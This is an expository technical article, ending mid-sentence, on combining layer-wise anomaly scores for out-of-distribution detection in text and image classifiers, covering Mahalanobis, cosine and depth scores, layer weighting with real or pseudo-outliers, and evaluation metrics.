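# Combining layer-wise scores for out-of-distribution detection without outlier data

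## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's layers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. The task matters particularly for classifiers, because a classifier assigns one of a fixed list of labels to every input, even an OOD one.

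A bank might train a text classifier to sort customers' messages into 77 intents, such as a card that never arrived or a transfer still pending. If a customer pastes in a film review, no intent fits, but the classifier's final step, the softmax, still converts its raw outputs into 77 probabilities that sum to one. The classifier therefore still picks a most likely intent, and the probability it assigns to that intent may look normal. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) includes this mismatch in its benchmark, which pairs Banking77, a public dataset of 77 banking intents, with two collections of film reviews, SST2 and IMDB.

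Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the problem to the closed-set assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. They also distinguish OOD detection from related tasks that use many of the same methods. Novelty detection treats the whole training set as one normal class. Open-set recognition trains on some classes of a dataset and tests on all of them. Anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples in the training set. The bank's case differs from all three because its training data are clean and have 77 labels, and the classifier must keep sorting ordinary messages while a separate check catches the film review.

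An add-on called a post-hoc detector can flag unfamiliar inputs. It leaves the classifier's weights unchanged (the classifier is "frozen") and uses values the classifier already computes. Before deployment, an engineer runs the training data through the classifier once and stores some statistics. After deployment, the detector scores each message the classifier processes. If the score is too high, the message goes to a human instead of the department the classifier picked.

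### Layers, embeddings and thresholds

A neural network computes in stages. Each stage, or layer, takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and the list that layer $\ell$ outputs for an input $x$ is the embedding $z_\ell$. The base version of BERT, a widely used text encoder, has twelve such layers, all with embeddings of the same length. With $L$ layers $f_1, \dots, f_L$ and a last function $h$ that produces one raw output per class (the logits), the whole classifier is

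$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(h(f_L(\cdots f_1(x)))\big).$$

A base score measures how unusual an input's embedding at one layer is compared with the embeddings of the training examples at that layer. A higher score means a more unusual embedding. The detector flags $x$ as OOD if its final score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The engineer can set $\gamma$ without outliers by scoring some ID examples and choosing a value that only a small share of them, commonly 5%, exceed. Measuring how many film reviews the detector catches, however, requires outliers.

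### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

Researchers mostly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. It needs no threshold, and a value of 0.5 is chance while 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, but papers differ on which class they call "positive".

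*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of ID inputs.

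These can be very different numbers for one and the same detector. Take twenty banking questions and twenty film reviews with the following scores:

| Score | Banking questions (ID) | Film reviews (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 12 |

If OOD is the positive class, the detector must catch 19 of the 20 reviews. The engineer sets $\gamma = 2$, so the detector flags everything scoring 3 or more. This includes two banking questions (scoring 5 and 7), and FPR95 is 2/20, or 10%. If ID is the positive class, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 banking questions, which raises $\gamma$ to 5. Eight reviews now pass as banking questions, and FPR95 is 8/20, or 40%. AUROC is 0.96 under either convention, because the review scores higher than the question in 384 of the 400 possible pairs.

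Papers commonly use either OOD or ID as the positive class. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* uses OOD, while *In or Out?* (2023), a critique of image benchmarks, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use ID. FPR95 values from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even on identical data.

Neither convention accounts for how rare outliers are. If one message in a thousand is a film review, a detector that flags 10% of banking questions produces about a hundred false alarms for every review it catches, whatever its AUROC.

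Near the top of its range, a small difference in AUROC can also mean a large difference in practice. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned the text encoder RoBERTa-large on four classification datasets in turn and used the other tasks' data as outliers. Scoring by the highest softmax probability gave an average AUROC of 94.1%. Scoring by Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an embedding lies from the training data, raised it to 98.5% and cut the share of outliers accepted at 95% ID acceptance from 35.0% to 7.3%.

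The same experiments show that results depend heavily on the choice of outliers. When Zhou and colleagues used one held-out class of a dataset as the OOD data, so that outliers and training examples came from the same corpus, no method reached an AUROC of 80%. For a classifier trained on 77 banking intents, a film review is easier to detect as an outlier than a banking question with a new intent.

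Researchers also disagree somewhat about which inputs should count as OOD. Zhou and colleagues use the term mainly for semantic shift, where the input belongs to none of the trained classes. A question about a late card, written in a style absent from the training data, is a non-semantic shift. It also comes from another distribution, but the classifier may well label it correctly. A detector that measures distance from the training data can flag both kinds of shift, and when it flags a non-semantic one, it can reject a message that the classifier would have handled.

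### Three base scores

The best-known base score is the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought to neural classifiers. For each layer $\ell$ and class $y$, take the mean $\mu_{\ell,y}$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{\ell,y}$ of the training embeddings. The score is

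$$s_M(z_\ell, y) = (z_\ell - \mu_{\ell,y})^\top \, \Sigma_{\ell,y}^{-1} \, (z_\ell - \mu_{\ell,y}).$$

(Strictly, this is the squared distance, though this is seldom stated in papers.) The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it, so a small deviation in a direction with little variation can add more to the score than a large deviation in a direction with a lot. For example, a deviation of 2 units in a direction with variance 4 adds $2^2/4 = 1$ to the score, while a deviation of 0.5 units in a direction with variance 0.01 adds $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$.

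*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* uses the formula above, with a separate covariance for each class. Lee and colleagues instead pooled all classes into a single covariance $\Sigma_\ell$ per layer. Pooling assumes that every class has the same covariance, which is unlikely to be true, but the estimate uses far more data. If a class has fewer training examples than the embedding has dimensions, its covariance matrix has no inverse. This can easily happen with 77 intents, and one solution is to use a pseudo-inverse.

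The second base score is the maximum cosine similarity, with a minus sign so that higher still means more unusual:

$$s_C(z_\ell) = -\max_{i} \frac{\langle z_\ell, z_{\ell,i} \rangle}{\lVert z_\ell \rVert \, \lVert z_{\ell,i} \rVert},$$

where $z_{\ell,i}$ runs over the layer-$\ell$ embeddings of the training examples. The score depends only on the angle to the nearest training example, in whatever class, and ignores the length of the embedding. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data. Zhou and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbour in the ID validation set, whereas *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* searches the training set. This affects more than the running time. A training example compared with the full training set finds itself, at similarity 1, so anyone who wants to know how ID inputs normally score has to use held-out examples or leave each example out of its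 own search.

Integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth is the third, and it comes from statistics, where Ramsay, Durocher and Leblanc (2019), in *Integrated rank-weighted depth*, studied it as one of a family of measures of how central a point is in a cloud of data. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, applied it to text classifiers. Draw $K$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_K$. Along each direction, find the share of class-$y$ training embeddings that lie at or below the new point:

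$$p_k = \frac{1}{N_y} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} \mathbb{1}\{\langle u_k, z_{\ell,i} - z_\ell \rangle \le 0\}, \qquad D(z_\ell, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\{p_k,\, 1 - p_k\}.$$

Here $N_y$ is the number of training examples in class $y$. For example, with ten training points and two directions, a new point might have three training points below it along the first direction and none along the second. Its values are then $\min\{0.3, 0.7\} = 0.3$ and $0$, which average to a depth of 0.15.

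Depth runs the other way from the first two scores. A point in the middle of the cloud has a depth near 0.5, and a point outside the cloud in every direction has a depth of 0. To keep one orientation throughout, the base score is the negative, $s_{\mathrm{IRW}} = -D$. (Some authors multiply the depth by two, as does *Differentially private multivariate medians* (2022); that changes the scale and nothing else.)

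Depth depends on ranks rather than distances, so it doesn't need a covariance matrix or its inverse, and its computation time grows in proportion to the number of directions, examples and dimensions. However, depth saturates once a point is outside the class's cloud along a given direction. Moving the point ten times further out doesn't change its depth along that direction, whereas its Mahalanobis distance would grow a hundredfold if its whole displacement from the mean grew tenfold.

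### Why layers disagree

Any of these scores can be computed at every layer, and the last layer, the usual choice when only one is used, is not always the best. When Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector, they trained DenseNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured AUROC for each block. For several kinds of outlier, scores from earlier blocks had higher AUROC than scores from the final features. The last layer is often not the best one in text classifiers either.

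*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) suggests a reason. The paper takes the final 512-dimensional features of a ResNet, another image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and splits them into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary, ordered from most variation to least. The first nine components gave 94.1% classification accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the other 503 were better for detecting photographs of house numbers as OOD, with an AUROC of 94.05%, compared with 88.09% for the first nine. This was also slightly higher than the 93.92% for the full set.

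Much of the outlier signal was in directions that classification hardly uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi made this comparison within a single layer, so extending it to differences between layers is an inference, though a natural one. Training optimizes the last layers to separate the classes, not to preserve other information. The features that mark an input as unfamiliar may be clear at layer 3 and mostly gone by layer 12, or they may appear only after the network has combined words into something like a topic.

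Whether the film review looks unfamiliar may depend on the layer. An early layer may place it far from every training message because its vocabulary has little to do with cards and transfers. A later layer, trained to sort complaints by intent, may place "two hours of waiting and nothing arrives" right next to messages from customers whose cards are late. Another outlier could consist of ordinary banking words in a nonsensical order, which might not look unusual in the early layers.

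### The score table

For one input $x$, computing a class-conditional base score at every layer and for every class gives a table with $L$ rows and $C$ columns,

$$S(x) = \big( s(z_\ell, y) \big)_{\ell = 1, \dots, L;\; y = 1, \dots, C}.$$

A twelve-layer encoder with 77 intents yields 924 numbers per message. Cosine similarity has no class axis, so its table is a single column of $L$ numbers. An aggregation rule is a function that reduces either table to one number, which the detector compares with $\gamma$. The rule may use $S(x)$ alone, or it may also use a reference set, the score tables of ID examples, to determine which patterns are normal.

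Scores are easier to combine across classes than across layers. An ID message should lie close to its own class and far from the other 76, so the natural summary is the minimum over classes. But the order of the two steps matters. Suppose that a message scores 1 for "card arrival" and 9 for "exchange rate" at layer 3, and 9 and 1 at layer 9. Taking the minimum at each layer first gives (1, 1), which looks ordinary. Grouping the scores by class first gives (1, 9) for "card arrival" and (9, 1) for "exchange rate", so neither class fits at both layers. Lee and colleagues chose the closest class separately at each layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* combines the layers within each class before taking the minimum over classes, which preserves the inconsistency.

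Combining scores across layers is harder than combining them across classes. Whichever order the detector uses, at some point it has a score vector with one base score per layer, and no layer is the right one in the way that one class is. Raw scores at different layers may also be on quite different scales. Given labelled outliers, a logistic regression can learn how much weight to give each layer, as in the detector of Lee and colleagues. Without them, the way the scores are combined can be based only on how the scores of ID inputs behave.

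A two-layer example shows what that leaves unresolved. At each layer, we subtract the ID mean from the scores and divide by the ID standard deviation, so that ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across ID inputs, so a banking question that looks a little odd at one layer usually looks a little odd at the other. The detector then receives two new inputs.

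| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 2 |
| Input B | 2 | −1 |

Input A is two standard deviations above the ID mean at both layers. Input B is equally unusual at layer 1, but at layer 2 it is closer to the training data than the average ID input is.

Because the two layers' scores are correlated, B is more unusual than its separate scores suggest. Among ID inputs, the best linear prediction of the layer-2 score is 0.8 times the layer-1 score, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. The prediction is 1.6 for both inputs. A's layer-2 score of 2 differs from it by 0.4, which is less than one standard deviation. B's score of −1 differs by 2.6, which is more than four. A's scores are therefore extreme but follow the pattern of ID inputs. B breaks that pattern, even though its layer-2 score is ordinary on its own.

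## Learning layer weights from outliers in the Mahalanobis detector

Whether input A or input B should get the higher score depends on what outliers look like, and the most direct way to find out is to collect some. Lee and colleagues did this in 2018, training a logistic regression on images labelled ID and OOD to weight the Mahalanobis distances from several layers of an image classifier.

### From an image to a score vector

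Lee and colleagues used two classifiers, a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, and extracted features at the end of each block of layers. Each block outputs a stack of feature maps, one per channel. They averaged each map over the image, so a block with 512 channels gives an embedding of 512 numbers.

At each block $\ell$, the engineer computes the class means $\mu_{\ell,c}$ and the pooled covariance from the $N$ training images:

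$$\Sigma_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (z_{\ell,i} - \mu_{\ell,c})(z_{\ell,i} - \mu_{\ell,c})^\top.$$

The formula subtracts each embedding's own class mean, so $\Sigma_\ell$ measures the spread within classes and ignores the distances between them.

If the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues conclude from this that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. The argument is weak because other distributions also lead to a softmax, and it covers only the final features, not those of earlier blocks. But the detector's performance depends little on whether the argument holds. When Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the class means with a single overall mean, which discards the labels, the final features of their CIFAR-10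 ResNet detected house numbers just as well.

For a new image $x$, the detector first finds the closest class $\hat c$ at block $\ell$. It then changes the image slightly to bring it closer to that class:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big( \nabla_x \, s_M(z_\ell(x), \hat{c}) \big).$$

The gradient shows whether increasing each pixel's value would increase or reduce the distance. The detector changes every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance. It then runs the perturbed image $\hat x$ through the classifier and uses the distance to the closest class as the base score $s_\ell$. Each block needs its own gradient and perturbed image, so the amount of computation grows with the number of blocks. The perturbation also requires a continuous input, so it can't be applied directly to the words of a bank customer's message.

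Kamoi and Kobayashi examined why moving every image closer to the training data can help, using the CIFAR-10 ResNet and SVHN, a set of house-number images. The perturbation shifted the features of the SVHN images further than those of the CIFAR-10 images. A very small step therefore reduced the distance of the outliers more, which is the opposite of what the detector needs. But a larger step overshot. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average distance of the SVHN images had risen far above its original value, while that of the CIFAR-10 images was still below its own. With other classifiers and outliers, the perturbation sometimes did not improve detection. The right $\varepsilon$ thus depends on the outliers, and Lee and colleagues chose it from eleven candidates between 0 and 0.2 using the same validation images as for the layer weights.

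### Fitting the weights

The logistic regression takes the score vector $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ and outputs a probability that the image is OOD:

$$P(\mathrm{OOD} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(b + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_L s_L)\big)}.$$

Training chooses the intercept $b$ and the weights $w_\ell$ that make the labels of the training examples most probable. The intercept only shifts the threshold, so only the weights affect the ranking of inputs and therefore the AUROC. Lee and colleagues expected training to give weights near zero to layers that don't help detection.

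They fitted the detector in two settings. In the first, the validation set had 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images from the same dataset that later supplied the test outliers. To detect SVHN images, for example, they used other SVHN images to choose both the weights and $\varepsilon$. In the second, they used no OOD images and took as negative examples ID images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the ResNet's accuracy from 93.67% to 23.98%.

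The following results are from the first setting, with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the outliers. The last column gives the share of SVHN images the detector rejects when it accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | AUROC (%) | SVHN caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 89.88 | 32.47 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.92 | 54.51 |
| Final features with perturbation | 98.30 | 92.26 |
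| All blocks, weighted | 98.37 | 91.45 |
| All blocks, weighted, with perturbation | 99.14 | 96.42 |

Weighting all the blocks raised the share of outliers caught from about 55% to 91%. But the weighted version used 1,000 outliers, while the plain single-layer score used none. The table has no row that combines the blocks with equal weights, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the extra layers and how much from having SVHN examples. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper similarly asked whether the distance, the combination of layers or the regression produced the results.

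### Why ID data cannot set the weights

Suppose ID score vectors have the probability density $p_{\mathrm{in}}(s)$ and OOD score vectors have the density $p_{\mathrm{out}}(s)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best detector ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{out}}(s)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(s)}.$$

Thresholding the likelihood ratio between OOD and ID data catches at least as many outliers as any other rule with the same rate of false alarms. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of ID and OOD examples approximates the logarithm of this ratio by a weighted sum of the layer scores.

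ID data, however plentiful, can determine only the denominator, so the numerator could be anything. For any region of score space, even one full of ordinary banking questions, some kind of outlier is concentrated there, and flagging that region would be the best rule for detecting it.

Detecting outliers without outlier data therefore requires an assumption about $p_{\mathrm{out}}$, whether stated or not. For instance, flagging inputs with a low $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ is equivalent to assuming that outliers are uniform over score space. This is a sensible default, but it depends on the scale of the scores, because a distribution that is uniform over the scores is not uniform over their logarithms.

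Logistic regression doesn't even offer a default. Given $n$ ID examples and no outliers, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + \exp(b + w \cdot s_i)\big).$$

For any weights, we can bring this loss as close to zero as we like by making $b$ more negative. With all weights at zero, an intercept of −5 gives a loss of 0.0067, and −10 gives 0.00005. The loss also approaches zero with weights of 7 and −7. Every training example is ID, so the regression can fit the data by always predicting ID, which leaves the weights undetermined. If the scores have mean 0 and training starts from zero weights, the weights stay at zero, and the finished rule gives the film review and the banking question the same score.

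### Weights for inputs A and B

The two-layer example, with its standardised scores and a correlation of 0.8, shows how strongly the weights depend on the outliers. Assume that the ID scores are Gaussian with covariance $R$, and that the outliers are Gaussian with the same covariance but a different centre $m$. The log-likelihood ratio is then

$$\log \Lambda(s) = m^\top R^{-1} s - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m^\top R^{-1} m, \qquad R^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

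This is linear in $s$, so a logistic regression with enough data finds the best weights, $w = R^{-1} m$. If the outliers are centred on A, at (2, 2), each weight is $(2 - 0.8 \times 2)/0.36$, or about 1.1. If they are centred on B, at (2, −1), the first weight is $(2 + 0.8)/0.36 \approx 7.8$ and the second is $(-1 - 1.6)/0.36 \approx -7.2$.

The A-trained rule is the sum of the two scores, multiplied by a constant. The B-trained rule mostly measures how far the layer-1 score exceeds the layer-2 score. The two scores are equal for input A, so the B-trained rule gives A only about 1.1. ID inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4.8 under this rule, which puts A 0.23 standard deviations above the ID mean. The rule misses A because about 41% of ID inputs score higher.

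The failure also goes the other way, though less severely. If each rule has a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs, it catches the following shares of outliers:

| Weights fitted on | Outliers centred on A | Outliers centred on B |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers centred on A | 68% | 13% |
| Outliers centred on B | 8% | 99.9% |

Because of its negative weight, the B-trained rule can rank outliers as more normal than ID inputs. An input at (0, 3) is average at layer 1 and three standard deviations above the mean at layer 2. The B-trained rule gives it a score 4.5 standard deviations below the ID mean, so it looks more normal than practically every ID input. For outliers of this kind, the AUROC would be close to 0, far worse than guessing.

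Training on both kinds of outlier helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. If half the outliers are centred on A and half on B, the best rule flags an input when either of the two likelihood ratios is high enough, and no single weighted sum of the scores can implement that rule.

### Testing on other outliers

In their first setting, Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights on the same kind of outlier they tested on. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that evaluation should assume the outliers are unknown, since otherwise the task is "a typical toy problem of two class classification". The reviewer acknowledged that earlier papers had done the same, and that the FGSM setting partly answered the objection.

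The layer weights were fitted on images from the same outlier dataset as the test images, though not on the test images themselves. The results therefore measure how well the detector finds outliers like those used to fit it, and overstate how well it would find unfamiliar ones.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this in 2020 by fitting the detector on SVHN images and then evaluating it on TinyImageNet, which has photographs of 200 types of object, and LSUN, which has photographs of scenes. They also repeated the FGSM experiment. The table shows AUROC in percent for the ResNet. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

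| ID data | Test outliers | Fitted on the same outliers (Lee and colleagues) | Fitted on SVHN (Kamoi and Kobayashi) | Fitted on FGSM (Lee and colleagues) | Fitted on FGSM (Kamoi and Kobayashi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.1 | – | 95.5 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 99.5 | 87.8 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.7 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.4 | – | 84.4 | 93.2 |
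| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 98.2 | 58.4 | 87.9 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.2 | 43.4 | 82.3 | 65.4 |

The detector looks close to perfect in every row when it is fitted on outliers from the dataset it is tested on. But when the CIFAR-100 detector is fitted on SVHN, it does worse than chance on LSUN, so it usually ranks an ID image as more unusual than an LSUN image. Negative layer weights could cause this, as they do for the input at (0, 3), but the detector also used the perturbation, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

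The drop in AUROC varied widely between classifiers. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, fitting on SVHN lowered the AUROC on LSUN only from 99.3% to 98.4%. When the classifiers were trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 provided the outliers for fitting, the AUROC on the other two datasets stayed at 99.7% or above.

The choice of outliers for fitting mattered as well. When Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted the CIFAR-100 ResNet detector on TinyImageNet instead, it reached 90.9% on SVHN and 98.4% on LSUN. Fitting on LSUN gave 92.5% on SVHN and 98.0% on TinyImageNet. Transfer between TinyImageNet and LSUN may be an easy test, since both consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and may share traces of the resizing. The SVHN results are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that fitting on varied photographs transfers better to house numbers than the reverse. An engineer with only ID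 data could not have known this beforehand.

### Adversarial images as pseudo-outliers

FGSM images are convenient because anyone with a classifier and its training data can make them. But using them to fit layer weights assumes that real outliers stand out at the same layers, and in the same proportions, as attacked ID images.

Lee and colleagues tested 18 combinations of classifier, ID data and outliers. In 13 of them, fitting the layer weights on FGSM images instead of real outliers reduced the AUROC by less than two points. The largest losses were 10 to 16 points, for the CIFAR-100 ResNet. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the Mahalanobis detector fitted only on FGSM images had a higher AUROC than ODIN tuned on real outliers. ODIN is an earlier method that uses the highest softmax probability after rescaling the logits and perturbing the image.

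Kamoi and Kobayashi's replication was less encouraging. They based their code on the original implementation and used the same candidates for $\varepsilon$, but their CIFAR-10 ResNet detector reached 67.5% on SVHN, compared with the 95.5% reported by Lee and colleagues. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, their result was better than the original on SVHN and worse on TinyImageNet and LSUN. When real outliers from the test dataset were available for fitting, the two papers agreed to the first decimal in all six ResNet rows of the table. The disagreement under FGSM suggests that pseudo-outliers don't determine the weights well, so small differences between runs can have large effects.

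An experiment with ODIN shows how pseudo-outliers can cause the regression to weight a score badly. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the score vector for a CIFAR-10 ResNet. When the regression was fitted on SVHN, this raised the AUROC on LSUN from 86.1% to 98.4%, so ODIN's score carries useful information about real outliers. But when the regression was fitted on FGSM images, adding the score lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 67.5% to 38.2%. FGSM directly attacks the classifier's predictions, which are what ODIN measures, so ODIN's score on FGSM images is a poor guide to its score on SVHN images.

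FGSM images may not even be a reliable stand-in for other adversarial images. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) built a detector for adversarial images that computes three scores at each of four layers and weights all twelve with a logistic regression. In their DenseNet classifiers, the middle layers were best at detecting FGSM images, but the last layer was generally best for the basic iterative method (BIM), which applies FGSM several times in smaller steps.

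With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, their DenseNet detector had an AUROC of 99.47% on BIM images when fitted on BIM, but only 60.27% when fitted on FGSM. A regression on the Mahalanobis scores alone fell only from 99.10% to 98.11%. More scores give the regression more ways to fit patterns specific to FGSM, which may be why the larger detector did so much worse here. This was its worst case. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it reached 99.62% on BIM after being fitted on FGSM. But Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights for unknown attacks may not be feasible.

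### Jigsaw images and EOOD

Jigsaw images are a second kind of pseudo-outlier. Each is an ID image cut into a three-by-three grid of tiles, which are then shuffled. The colours and textures remain, but the object is no longer recognisable. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, used jigsaw images to choose one block of a classifier, without fitting a weight for each block. Their base score is the average strength of a block's activations, which they expect to be high for ID images and low for outliers. For each block, they divide each training image's score by the score of its jigsaw version and average these ratios. They then pick the block with the highest average. In all three of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, this was the second- or third-last block.

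Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EOOD*, applied the same idea with a base score from information theory. If $B_{\ell-1}$ and $B_\ell$ are the feature maps before and after block $\ell$, the score is the conditional entropy

$$H(B_{\ell-1} \mid B_\ell) = H(B_{\ell-1}, B_\ell) - H(B_\ell),$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how much information a set of values contains. The conditional entropy is the information in the block's input that its output doesn't reveal. Yang and colleagues estimate it for each image from the distances between nearest neighbours. They then compute a ratio between ID and jigsaw images at every block and keep only the block with the largest one. For each new image, the conditional entropy at that block is the final score.

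This gives one block a weight of 1 and all others 0. It requires much less from the pseudo-outliers than a regression does, because the jigsaw images only have to identify a good block, not the relative weights of several. However, the detector can't pick up patterns across layers, so it would rate input B, which is unusual only in combination, as no more unusual than A.

Both methods assume that the block which best separates jigsaw images from ID images will also separate real outliers. Yu and colleagues argue that images with unfamiliar content but familiar low-level features are the hardest outliers to detect, so it makes sense to choose the block that detects them best. But outliers don't all lie on one scale from easy to hard, and a block that is good at detecting one kind may be bad at detecting another. Shuffling also creates straight seams between the tiles, and a block could score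 well just by detecting the seams.

The results therefore vary with the outliers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector of Yu and colleagues wrongly accepted only 7.13% of SVHN images when set to accept 95% of ID images. On Places365, a collection of scenes, it accepted 62.54%, slightly more than the 60.70% accepted using the highest softmax probability. They explain that Places365 resembles CIFAR-10 in low-level complexity and differs mainly in content. Yet jigsaw images are meant to represent this kind of outlier. The detector may have used the wrong block because it was selected with jigsaw images, or activation strength may be a poor base score for such outliers at any block.

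EOOD had the highest average AUROC of the seven detectors compared on all four of its CIFAR classifiers, but its results on single datasets were uneven. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and LSUN as the outliers, it wrongly accepted 7.98% of outliers with the WideResNet-28 classifier and 78.92% with VGG-16. Using the highest softmax probability as the score wrongly accepted fewer outliers with VGG-16 (72.49%).

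A layer that detects a jigsaw version of a banking question may not detect the film review. The jigsaw version has the same words as the original question in a scrambled order, while the film review has unfamiliar words in a normal order.

### When a rough proxy is good enough

A defender of pseudo-outliers can reply that they don't need to be realistic, only better than no information. Using equal weights also involves an assumption about outliers. In the two-layer example, equal weights are best only if outliers are equally unusual at both layers, as A is.

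Suppose the real outliers are centred on B, at (2, −1), and the engineer has pseudo-outliers centred on (2, 0), a full standard deviation off at layer 2. These give weights of about 5.6 and −4.4. With a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs, the rule catches 99.9% of the real outliers, almost as many as the ideal weights would, while equal weights catch 13%. But if the real outliers are centred on A, the same rule catches only 16%, compared with 68% for equal weights. A quite inaccurate proxy can therefore still be very useful, provided the direction of its error does little harm to detection.

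Real classifiers may also have layers that contribute only noise, which equal weights can't switch off. Even a crude pseudo-outlier might expose these.

How often this works in practice is less clear. Lee and colleagues did not report results for equal weights, so the closest comparison is with the final features alone, which need no outliers. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, these gave an AUROC of 93.92%. The full detector fitted on FGSM images did slightly better in the original experiments (95.5%) but much worse when Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated them (67.5%).

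Equal weights can also do well. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare an image's features with the average features of each class at several layers, and gives every layer the same weight. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its average AUROC over five outlier datasets was 95.00%, compared with 92.66% for the next best detector, which trains a separate anomaly detector at each of several layers and picks a layer for each image. The two also differ in their base scores, so the gain can't be credited to equal weights alone. Gul and colleagues also point out that EOOD's jigsaw images and entropy estimates add considerable computation, which a plain average avoids.

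## Summing or averaging across layers

The simplest aggregation rule is to sum or average the layer scores; both rank inputs identically. The rule has no weights to fit, so it needs no outliers. In the two-layer example, input A gets a mean of 2 and input B gets $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$. Across ID inputs, the mean of the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, because the layers have a correlation of 0.8. If the scores are Gaussian, about 1.8% of banking questions score higher than A and about 30% score higher than B. A threshold of 1.56 flags 5% of ID inputs, so the detector catches A but misses B.

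Other non-negative weights hardly help. The best of them for B puts zero weight on layer 2, which leaves B two standard deviations above the ID mean. Only a negative weight on layer 2 would move B further from the mean, and there is no reason to use one when averaging "unusualness".

The example also assumes that both layers' scores are on the same scale. Raw scores usually aren't, so the layer with the largest scores mostly determines the sum.

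### The Gram-matrix detector

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, designed an image detector that rescales each layer before summing. (The conference version is *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (2020).) Its base score measures how pairs of channels behave together. Let $F_\ell$ be the feature maps at layer $\ell$, written as a matrix with one row per channel and one column per pixel. The Gram matrix is

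$$G_\ell = F_\ell F_\ell^\top.$$

Entry $(i, j)$ multiplies channels $i$ and $j$ at each pixel and adds up the products, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Such matrices are a common summary of an image's textures and patterns. Sastry and Oore noticed that outliers could slip through because many tiny activations added up to ordinary-looking values. They therefore also computed higher-order versions,

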